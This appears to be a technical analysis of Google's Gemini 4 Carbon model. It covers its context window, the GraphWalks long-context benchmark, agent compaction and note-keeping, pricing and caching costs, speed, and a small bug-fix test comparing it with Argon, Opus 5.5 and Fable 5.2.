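The limits on input and output are separate from the size of the window.

| Limit | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Window (input, thinking and output together) | 1,048,576 |
| Output of a standard response | 65,536 |
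| Output of a background response | The window minus the input |

Input, thinking and the answer share the context window, and Google doesn't reserve a fixed part of it for input. A customer who wants room for a full standard response can send up to 983,040 tokens. An input of 1 million tokens would leave only 48,576 for thinking and the answer. Thinking also counts toward any cap a customer sets on response length, so a low cap can cut the answer off. According to ngrok, Google suggests a cap of at least 32,768 tokens.

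A background response is one that Google's servers generate without keeping the customer's connection open. It can be far longer than a standard response. With an input of 100,000 tokens, Carbon could write almost 950,000. Some customers can't use this mode because they go through a service that doesn't support it, such as ngrok's gateway.

In the Gemini app, the context window depends on the customer's subscription. AI Toolbox lists 32,000 tokens without a plan, 128,000 on AI Plus, and 1 million on AI Pro and AI Ultra. Carbon is available in the app only on AI Ultra, so its users there get 1 million tokens.

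### Energy and chips

techgear.gr made three other claims about Carbon: that it uses 60% fewer resources, that its energy footprint is close to zero, and that it relies on Google's seventh-generation TPUs (tensor processing units, the chips Google designs for AI). Nothing in Google's own summary of the announcement, or in Franzen's and HelenTech's accounts of it, supports techgear.gr on energy or chips.

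The claim about chips is plausible, since Google runs its Gemini models on TPUs and the seventh generation has been in use since 2025. The claim about resources is harder to believe if the comparison is with Argon. Carbon wrote about a third more output than Argon in paddo's test, so to use 60% fewer resources on the same work, it would have to use about 70% fewer per token (1 − 0.4/1.33). Google would have had good reason to advertise a gain of that size. The claim of a footprint close to zero can't be literally true of Carbon's electricity use, because the model runs in data centers and Google says it uses extra tokens to check its work.

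### How much text fits

Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates one token with about four characters, and 100 tokens with 60 to 80 English words. The table below applies those rates to Carbon's window and to one four times as large. The calculations use 500 words per page and an average of 40 characters, or ten tokens, per line of code.

| Content | Carbon's window | A window four times as large |
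|---|---|---|
| Characters | 4.2 million | 16.8 million |
| English words | 630,000–840,000 | 2.5–3.4 million |
| Pages | 1,260–1,680 | 5,000–6,700 |
| Lines of code | about 105,000 | about 420,000 |

The figures for code are the least certain, because programming languages differ in how much punctuation and indentation they use.

*War and Peace* is just under 600,000 words in English, so it would fit in Carbon's window, and the larger window would hold at least four copies. For a programmer, the difference matters most with codebases of 100,000 to 400,000 lines, a common size for a commercial product. If the online shop has 60,000 lines of code, Carbon can read all of it and still have over 400,000 tokens left for the task. A shop with 300,000 lines would need about 3 million tokens, so Carbon can't read it all at once.

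Output is more limited than input. At the same rates, a standard response of 65,536 tokens is about 6,500 lines of code or 39,000 to 52,000 words. That is plenty for an agent, which usually writes one command or one edit at a time, but too short for a full translation of a long novel.

### GraphWalks: using what is in the window

A model may accept a million tokens and still fail to use most of the information in them. In the simplest long-input tests, the model has to find one fact hidden in a long text, which it can do by matching a few words. GraphWalks, which OpenAI published in 2025, is harder because the model has to combine facts from many places.

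The input is a long list of one-way links between points that have meaningless names. The links are in no useful order. Suppose the list has 40,000 lines, and these are the only ones that involve the points below:

| Line | Link |
|---|---|
| 310 | 7f → c2 |
| 4,052 | 9a → 3e |
| 11,700 | 3e → b1 |
| 18,266 | b1 → e8 |
| 23,904 | c2 → 5d |
| 31,518 | 3e → 7f |
| 37,040 | b1 → c2 |

The question is which points are exactly two links away from 3e. The model has to do three things:

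1. Find every link that starts at 3e. Lines 11,700 and 31,518 lead to b1 and 7f.
2. Find every link that starts at b1 or 7f. Lines 310, 18,266 and 37,040 lead to c2, e8 and c2 again.
3. Remove the duplicate. The answer is c2 and e8.

Only line 31,518, near the other end of the text, shows that line 310 matters. The model has to follow the direction of the links, since 9a leads to 3e but not the reverse, and stop before 5d, which is three links away. If it overlooks line 11,700, it never reaches b1 and leaves e8 out of its answer.

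Another kind of GraphWalks question asks for every point that links directly to a given one. For c2, the answer is 7f and b1.

OpenAI's scoring gives partial credit through the F1 score, which is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). *P* is the share of the model's answers that are correct, and *R* is the share of the correct answers that the model found. A model that answered only c2 would have *P* = 1 and *R* = 0.5, for a score of 0.67. A model that answered c2, e8 and 5d would have *P* = 0.67 and *R* = 1, for a score of 0.8.

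#### Carbon's lead

ClawBeat reports that Carbon leads GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 by 24 points on long-input reasoning. This is almost certainly the GraphWalks result, because Aleinikov also lists long context among Carbon's biggest leads and says GraphWalks is the test Google ran on every model.

ClawBeat reports the gap but not the scores, which are needed to judge how dependable each model is in practice. If Carbon scored 94% and its closest rival 70%, only Carbon would be fairly dependable. If they scored 64% and 40%, Carbon would still be far ahead, but both models' answers would need checking whenever they traced links through a long document.

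Google ran the test on all three models, so it presumably chose inputs short enough to fit each model's window. In that case, Carbon's lead comes from how well it uses a long text, and a model with a window of 4 million tokens could have scored lower.

GraphWalks resembles some programming work. Before changing the shop's discount routine, for example, an agent should find out which routines call it, and then which routines call those. But a coding agent can get an exact list by searching the code for each routine's name, while GraphWalks is meant to test what the model can do by reading alone. Carbon's lead is therefore likely to matter less in programming than in work where searching for a name doesn't help, such as comparing contracts that describe the same obligation in different words.

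The bug fixes that Kernel studied also suggest that the lead doesn't fully carry over to agents. Carbon reread code far more often than Astra did, and a model that uses its context window well should seldom need to read the same text twice.

### How an agent can work for longer than its window

A run that lasts for days can easily produce more text than either window can hold. If an agent takes 5,000 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the record comes to 5 million tokens. A window of 1 million tokens is still enough, because the agent doesn't need most of that record at any one time. After the shop's agent has repaired the discount routine, it needs a record of what it changed and why, but no longer needs the 40 search results it looked through.

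Harnesses take advantage of this in several ways, including compaction. Suppose the harness summarizes the record whenever it reaches 800,000 tokens, and each summary is 20,000 tokens long. Each compaction then makes room for another 780,000 tokens of work, so the agent finishes the 5-million-token run with six compactions.

Compaction can lose important details because whoever writes the summary, usually the model itself, has to choose what to keep before it is clear what will matter later. The summary might record that the agent fixed the discount routine but omit that the shop stores a 20% tax rate as 0.2, not 20. Two days later, the agent could write an invoice routine that wrongly divides the rate by 100.

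An agent can reduce this risk by keeping notes in a file. While moving the shop to a new tax service, it might write down how the shop stores tax rates, which parts are finished, and which tests still fail. Later compactions don't affect the file, so the agent can reread it whenever it needs to. But the notes go out of date if the agent changes the code without updating them, and they don't help if the agent doesn't check them.

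The code is also in files, so the agent can reread the part it needs instead of keeping all of it in the window. Google made this easier in September, when it updated the version of the Antigravity agent that it hosts for developers. The new version has tools for finding files by name and searching their contents. It reads files by line number and edits them by replacing a range of lines, whereas the previous version had to rewrite the whole file to make any edit. By November this agent supported Carbon, according to Digital Matters.

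A file with 2,000 lines takes up about 20,000 tokens. An agent that searches it for "tax" and reads 60 lines around the match adds about 600 tokens to the record, plus the search results. To change three of those lines, the old version would have written out all 20,000 tokens again, while the new one writes a few dozen. The old version also couldn't have rewritten a file of more than about 6,500 lines in one standard response.

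Google has applied the same idea to video. In September it let three of its smaller models request only the frames, sound or transcript they need from a long video. Google reports that this uses up to 88% fewer tokens than processing the whole video.

With `/swarm`, a team of agents spreads the work over several context windows. Six agents could have up to 6 million tokens between them, more than the window techgear.gr described. But no single agent has all of it in its own window, so the team depends on what its members post to the shared message board.

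### What a larger window would add

A window of 4 million tokens would still be useful for long runs, mainly because the harness could summarize less often. If it compacted the record at 3.2 million tokens, the 5-million-token run would need one compaction instead of six. If each compaction independently had a 5% chance of losing something essential, the chance of finishing the run without such a loss would be 95% with the larger window and about 74% (0.95⁶) with Carbon's.

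The agent would also depend less on searching, which finds only what the agent looks for. If the tax is named "levy" in one of the shop's older routines, a search for "tax" will miss it, but a model with all the code in its window might detect that the routine does the same calculation. Similarly, in office work, an agent may not detect a contradiction between two documents until it has read both.

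Both benefits depend on the model using a long text as effectively as a short one, and models generally become less accurate as the input grows. A model that missed one relevant line in ten at 4 million tokens might do worse than one that worked from a good summary. A fuller window also makes each step slower and more expensive, because the harness normally sends the whole record to the model every time. Even with a window of 4 million tokens, an agent would often do better to keep notes and read only the lines it needs.

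## Cost, speed and a test on production code

Google sold Carbon at half price for its first weeks, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The standard prices of $4 and $20 had taken effect by 1 December (Faisal, 2026, *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*).

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
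| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon, until 30 November | $2 | $10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon, from 1 December | $4 | $20 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $15 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |

The price of Fable 5.2 follows from Franzen's remark that Carbon's introductory rates were a quarter of Fable's.

Google charges the output price for a model's reasoning as well as its answer. In Faisal's example, a coding agent sends Carbon 20,000 tokens and gets 5,000 back, including its reasoning. That step cost 9 cents in November and costs 18 cents now.

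Google charges half the standard price for requests that can wait and 1.8 times the standard price for priority service. The cheaper rate has limited use for agents, because each step needs the result of the previous one. For long tasks, it helps more that Google Cloud lists one rate for Carbon regardless of input length, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro's input price doubles once a request exceeds 200,000 tokens.

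### Why output is only a third of the bill

Carbon and Opus 5.5 now have the same price per token, but they don't cost the same to use. In October, Artificial Analysis calculated the average cost per task on its Intelligence Index, using standard prices for the two Gemini models.

| Model | Cost per task |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | $10.04 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | $7.76 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | $7.68 |
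| GPT-6 Astra (max) | $6.25 |

Carbon wrote 123,000 tokens per task, and Opus wrote 173,000. At $20 per million tokens, Carbon's output cost $2.46 per task, so the other $5.30 must have been spent on input. Input costs more than output, even though the instructions for a task are usually short, because the customer pays for the agent's whole record each time the harness resends it.

Google makes this affordable by storing, or caching, the part of the record its servers have already processed. Cached input costs $0.20 per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal price.

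Suppose an agent takes 200 steps on a hard task, and each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record. The model reads all 200,000 tokens once as new input, which costs $0.80. It also rereads the earlier part of the record at every step, for a total of 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 199), or 19.9 million tokens, which cost $3.98 at the cached price. The total of $4.78 is close to Carbon's actual $5.30, although that figure is an average over long agent tasks and short questions. Without caching, the same input would cost about $80.

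Rereading also makes long tasks disproportionately expensive. With 400 steps, the agent would reread four times as much, which would cost about $16. Compaction therefore saves money as well as space in the context window.

The bill also depends on how reliably the cache works. If 5% of the reread tokens were missing from the cache, the average price of rereading would rise from $0.20 to $0.39 per million tokens (0.95 × $0.20 + 0.05 × $4), and the $3.98 would become nearly $8.

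Artificial Analysis' *Google*, a November comparison of the models available through Google, reported some strange cost differences, which caching probably explains. Argon at high effort cost $7.68 per task on Vertex, Google's service for businesses, but $9.95 on AI Studio, its service for developers, even though the score and token prices were the same. Opus 5.5 cost $21.07 through Google, twice the October figure. A company planning to run many long tasks should measure its own costs, which may differ from the published ones.

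### Effort levels

The same comparison includes several effort levels.

| Model and effort | Intelligence Index | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon (xhigh) | 61 | $6.44 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 60 | $7.76 | 32.8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (high) | 60 | $3.74 | 15.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 59 | $21.07 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 58 | $6.59 | 24.1 |
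| Gemini 4 Carbon (low) | 54 | $7.19 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high), Vertex | 50 | $7.68 | 34.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (low) | 35 | $2.64 | 3.0 |

Carbon was slower and more expensive at low effort than at medium, and scored four points lower, so there is little reason to use the low setting. Kernel cites a timing by the developer Theo, who waited over 22 minutes for Carbon at low effort and under ten for Opus 5.5 at high effort.

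The effort setting changes Opus's cost per task far more than Carbon's. Opus cost eight times as much at max as at low, while Carbon's most expensive level cost only 18% more than its cheapest. "Medium" for Carbon is therefore close to its full effort, but "medium" may mean something quite different for a Claude model.

Neon is Carbon's most serious competitor on cost. At high effort, it matched Carbon's score for less than half the money and in less than half the time. Artificial Analysis also scored Neon at 59 and Carbon at 55 on the revised Coding Agent Index. Neon is the sensible model to try first unless a customer has a task on which Carbon is clearly better.

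### Speed

Artificial Analysis calculates time per task by dividing output tokens by output speed. On 18 November Carbon produced about 57 tokens per second, so 123,000 tokens took 36 minutes. Neon produced about 15% more tokens per task but was almost twice as fast. This measure leaves out time an agent spends waiting for other programs, such as a slow test suite.

Carbon appears to have slowed after its public release. On 11 November paddo quoted 26 minutes per task from Artificial Analysis. A week later the figure was 36 minutes, and then about 33 in the comparison above. If Carbon generated the same number of tokens per task each time, its speed fell from about 79 tokens per second to 57, then rose to about 62. Heavier demand could have caused the drop, but three readings aren't enough to establish a trend.

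Requests to Carbon also failed unusually often. In the November comparison, its failure rate was 14.4% at high effort and 4.6% at medium, against 1.6% for Neon at high. At 14.4%, an agent that retries every failed request has to send about 17% more requests. These failures mainly waste time, since Google generally charges only for successful requests. However, since 13 November it has also charged for responses longer than 32,000 tokens that a timeout cuts off.

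### paddo's test

The day after Carbon's public release, paddo measured the cost of a working bug fix on real code. Averages over many kinds of tasks are a poor guide to this cost.

The test uses six changes that programmers had already made to one company's production code. For each run, paddo restored the code to its state before the change, gave the agent a prompt, and graded the result with the tests that came with the original change. Each model had 20 runs at medium effort, with the same prompts.

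| 20 runs per model | Carbon | Argon | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean runs | 17 | 16 | 13 | 13 |
| New tests passed | 96% | 98% | 92% | 92% |
| Output tokens | 1.82 million | 1.37 million | 450,000 | 494,000 |
| Total cost | $60.38 | $57.68 | $60.14 | $38.45 |
| Cost per clean run | $3.55 | $3.61 | $4.63 | $2.96 |
| Cost per clean run, December prices | $7.10 | $7.21 | $4.63 | $2.96 |

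The last two rows show paddo's totals divided by the number of clean runs. The December row doubles the cost of the two Gemini models and assumes Anthropic's prices stayed the same.

Carbon had the most clean runs of any model paddo had tested, and no model broke a previously passing test. But Carbon took an average of 30 minutes per fix (46 minutes in the slowest run). It probably spent most of that time generating tokens. It produced 91,000 tokens per run, which would take 19 minutes at 79 tokens per second and 27 minutes at 57.

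#### Could chance explain Carbon's lead?

Carbon's four-run lead over the Claude models is weak evidence that it is better at this work. Carbon failed three runs and Opus failed seven, out of a combined 40. If the two models were equally reliable and all the runs were independent, a split at least this uneven would happen about 27% of the time (two-sided Fisher exact test).

The runs also weren't independent, because paddo repeated the same six changes. Every model failed Change C. Carbon failed it in all three runs, on the same four tests each time, and had no other failures.

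Comparing changes instead of runs is more cautious. If Opus also failed Change C three times, its other four failures affected at most four changes. When two equally good models differ on four changes, there is a one in eight chance that the same model does better on all four (2 × 0.5⁴). So even the arrangement of failures most favorable to Carbon would not meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. The same is true of Carbon's comparison with Fable 5.2, which had as many clean runs as Opus.

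The comparison with Argon is closer still, since the whole difference comes from one failed run on one change. The harnesses also differed, as paddo had tested Argon in Claude Code but ran Carbon in Antigravity CLI. paddo doubts that this affected the result, because Argon passed Change B four times out of four in both harnesses. This is only weak evidence, because a change that Argon passes every time can't show whether one harness gives it a small advantage.

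The effort setting is a bigger problem for the comparison with Claude. If Carbon's medium setting is near its maximum and Claude's medium setting is well below Claude's maximum, the test compares Carbon almost at its best with a cheaper, faster version of Claude. That is fair for someone who uses medium effort every day, but it doesn't show which model is more capable.

#### What a clean run is worth

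At the prices charged during the test, Carbon cost about 20% more per clean run than Opus 5.5. At December prices, it costs 2.4 times as much. The difference could be larger, because paddo wasn't sure whether Antigravity counts reasoning tokens as output tokens. If it doesn't, Carbon's total was $69, or about $8.10 per clean run at December prices.

Cost per clean run leaves out the cost of dealing with failures. At December prices, an average run costs $6.04 with Carbon and $1.92 with Opus, a difference of $4.12. If their success rates of 85% and 65% are accurate, Carbon avoids one more failure than Opus in every five runs, on average. Carbon is therefore cheaper overall if a failure costs more than $4.12 / 0.20, or about $21. A programmer could easily spend $21 of paid time reading a faulty change, working out what is wrong and starting again.

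The test is too small to establish whether Carbon is more reliable. If it is, that would justify its price, at least for a customer who doesn't mind the wait.

#### A different result from SemiAnalysis

The research firm SemiAnalysis found the opposite, that Carbon cost less than Opus 5.5. According to TecStudio's *Gemini 4 Carbon perde por pouco para Claude em benchmark* (2026), Carbon cost $16 per task on the firm's GDPx benchmark and Opus cost $51, though Opus scored slightly higher. If the $16 reflects the introductory price, Carbon would cost $32 per task at the regular price, which is still less than Opus.

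These results don't necessarily conflict with paddo's. Opus is cheap at medium effort and expensive at max, so which model is cheaper can depend on the effort setting. Artificial Analysis also found Carbon cheaper than Opus when it ran Opus at max.

### Subscription quotas

Most individual programmers pay a monthly fee rather than a price per token, so their limit is the plan's quota. paddo used the $99.99 Google AI Ultra plan and started four parallel sessions at 9:04 a.m. The quota ran out at 11:08, when 13 runs had finished and another four were under way. The sessions had used about $50 worth of tokens at the introductory price. The quota reset two hours later, and the remaining seven runs fitted into the next period.

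paddo expects that a single session would last until the quota resets, but at 30 minutes per fix it would deliver only about ten fixes in five hours. A commenter on the forum Hacker News also reported barely finishing one project with Carbon on the same plan.

The plan is still cheaper than paying by the token. paddo's 20 runs would cost about $121 at December prices, more than a month's subscription. Google also sells a larger plan, Ultra 20x, for $199.99 a month. The smaller plan is Ultra 5x, so the names suggest that the larger one offers four times the usage, for twice the price.

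Rival subscriptions seem to provide much more usage for the same price. Kernel assumes that a fully used $200 plan provides tokens worth 3 times its price for Carbon, 13 times for GPT-6 Astra and 40 times for Opus 5.5. That would be $600 worth of Carbon or $8,000 worth of Opus each month. At paddo's average cost per run, the plans would cover about 100 runs with Carbon and more than 4,000 with Opus. These are rough estimates, but even with a large error, subscribers would still get far more usage from Opus.

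EconoTimes' *Google Broadens Gemini 4 Carbon Access With Researcher Program* (2026) reports that researchers can apply for six months of free access to Carbon and Argon at Antigravity's highest usage tier.

### Is Carbon just Argon with a bigger budget?

paddo's conclusion that Carbon is Argon with a bigger budget fits the test results, since the two models solved nearly the same runs. Google's own statement that Carbon uses more tokens than Argon points the same way.

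Carbon's nine-point gain on the Intelligence Index at almost the same cost per task is compatible with this, because models can cost the same while producing different amounts of output. In paddo's test, Carbon produced a third more output than Argon, but its total bill was only 5% higher. At the introductory price, Carbon's output cost $18.20 and Argon's $13.70, while everything else cost about $42 for Carbon and $44 for Argon. On the Intelligence Index, Carbon could also have reasoned more than Argon and offset the cost by spending less on input.

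The November results at different effort levels are better evidence. If Carbon's advantage came only from a bigger budget, it should disappear when Carbon costs less to run than Argon. At medium effort, Carbon cost $6.59 per task, about 14% less than Argon at high effort on Vertex, and still scored eight points more, compared with a ten-point lead at higher effort. This suggests that Google improved the model as well as letting it work longer, although Carbon may still have written more than Argon.

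paddo's test could hardly have detected such an improvement. Carbon passed every run except those on Change C, which no model could solve, and Argon was one run short of the same result. A harder set of changes might have separated them. For bug fixes that Argon already handles, though, the test gives little reason to choose Carbon.
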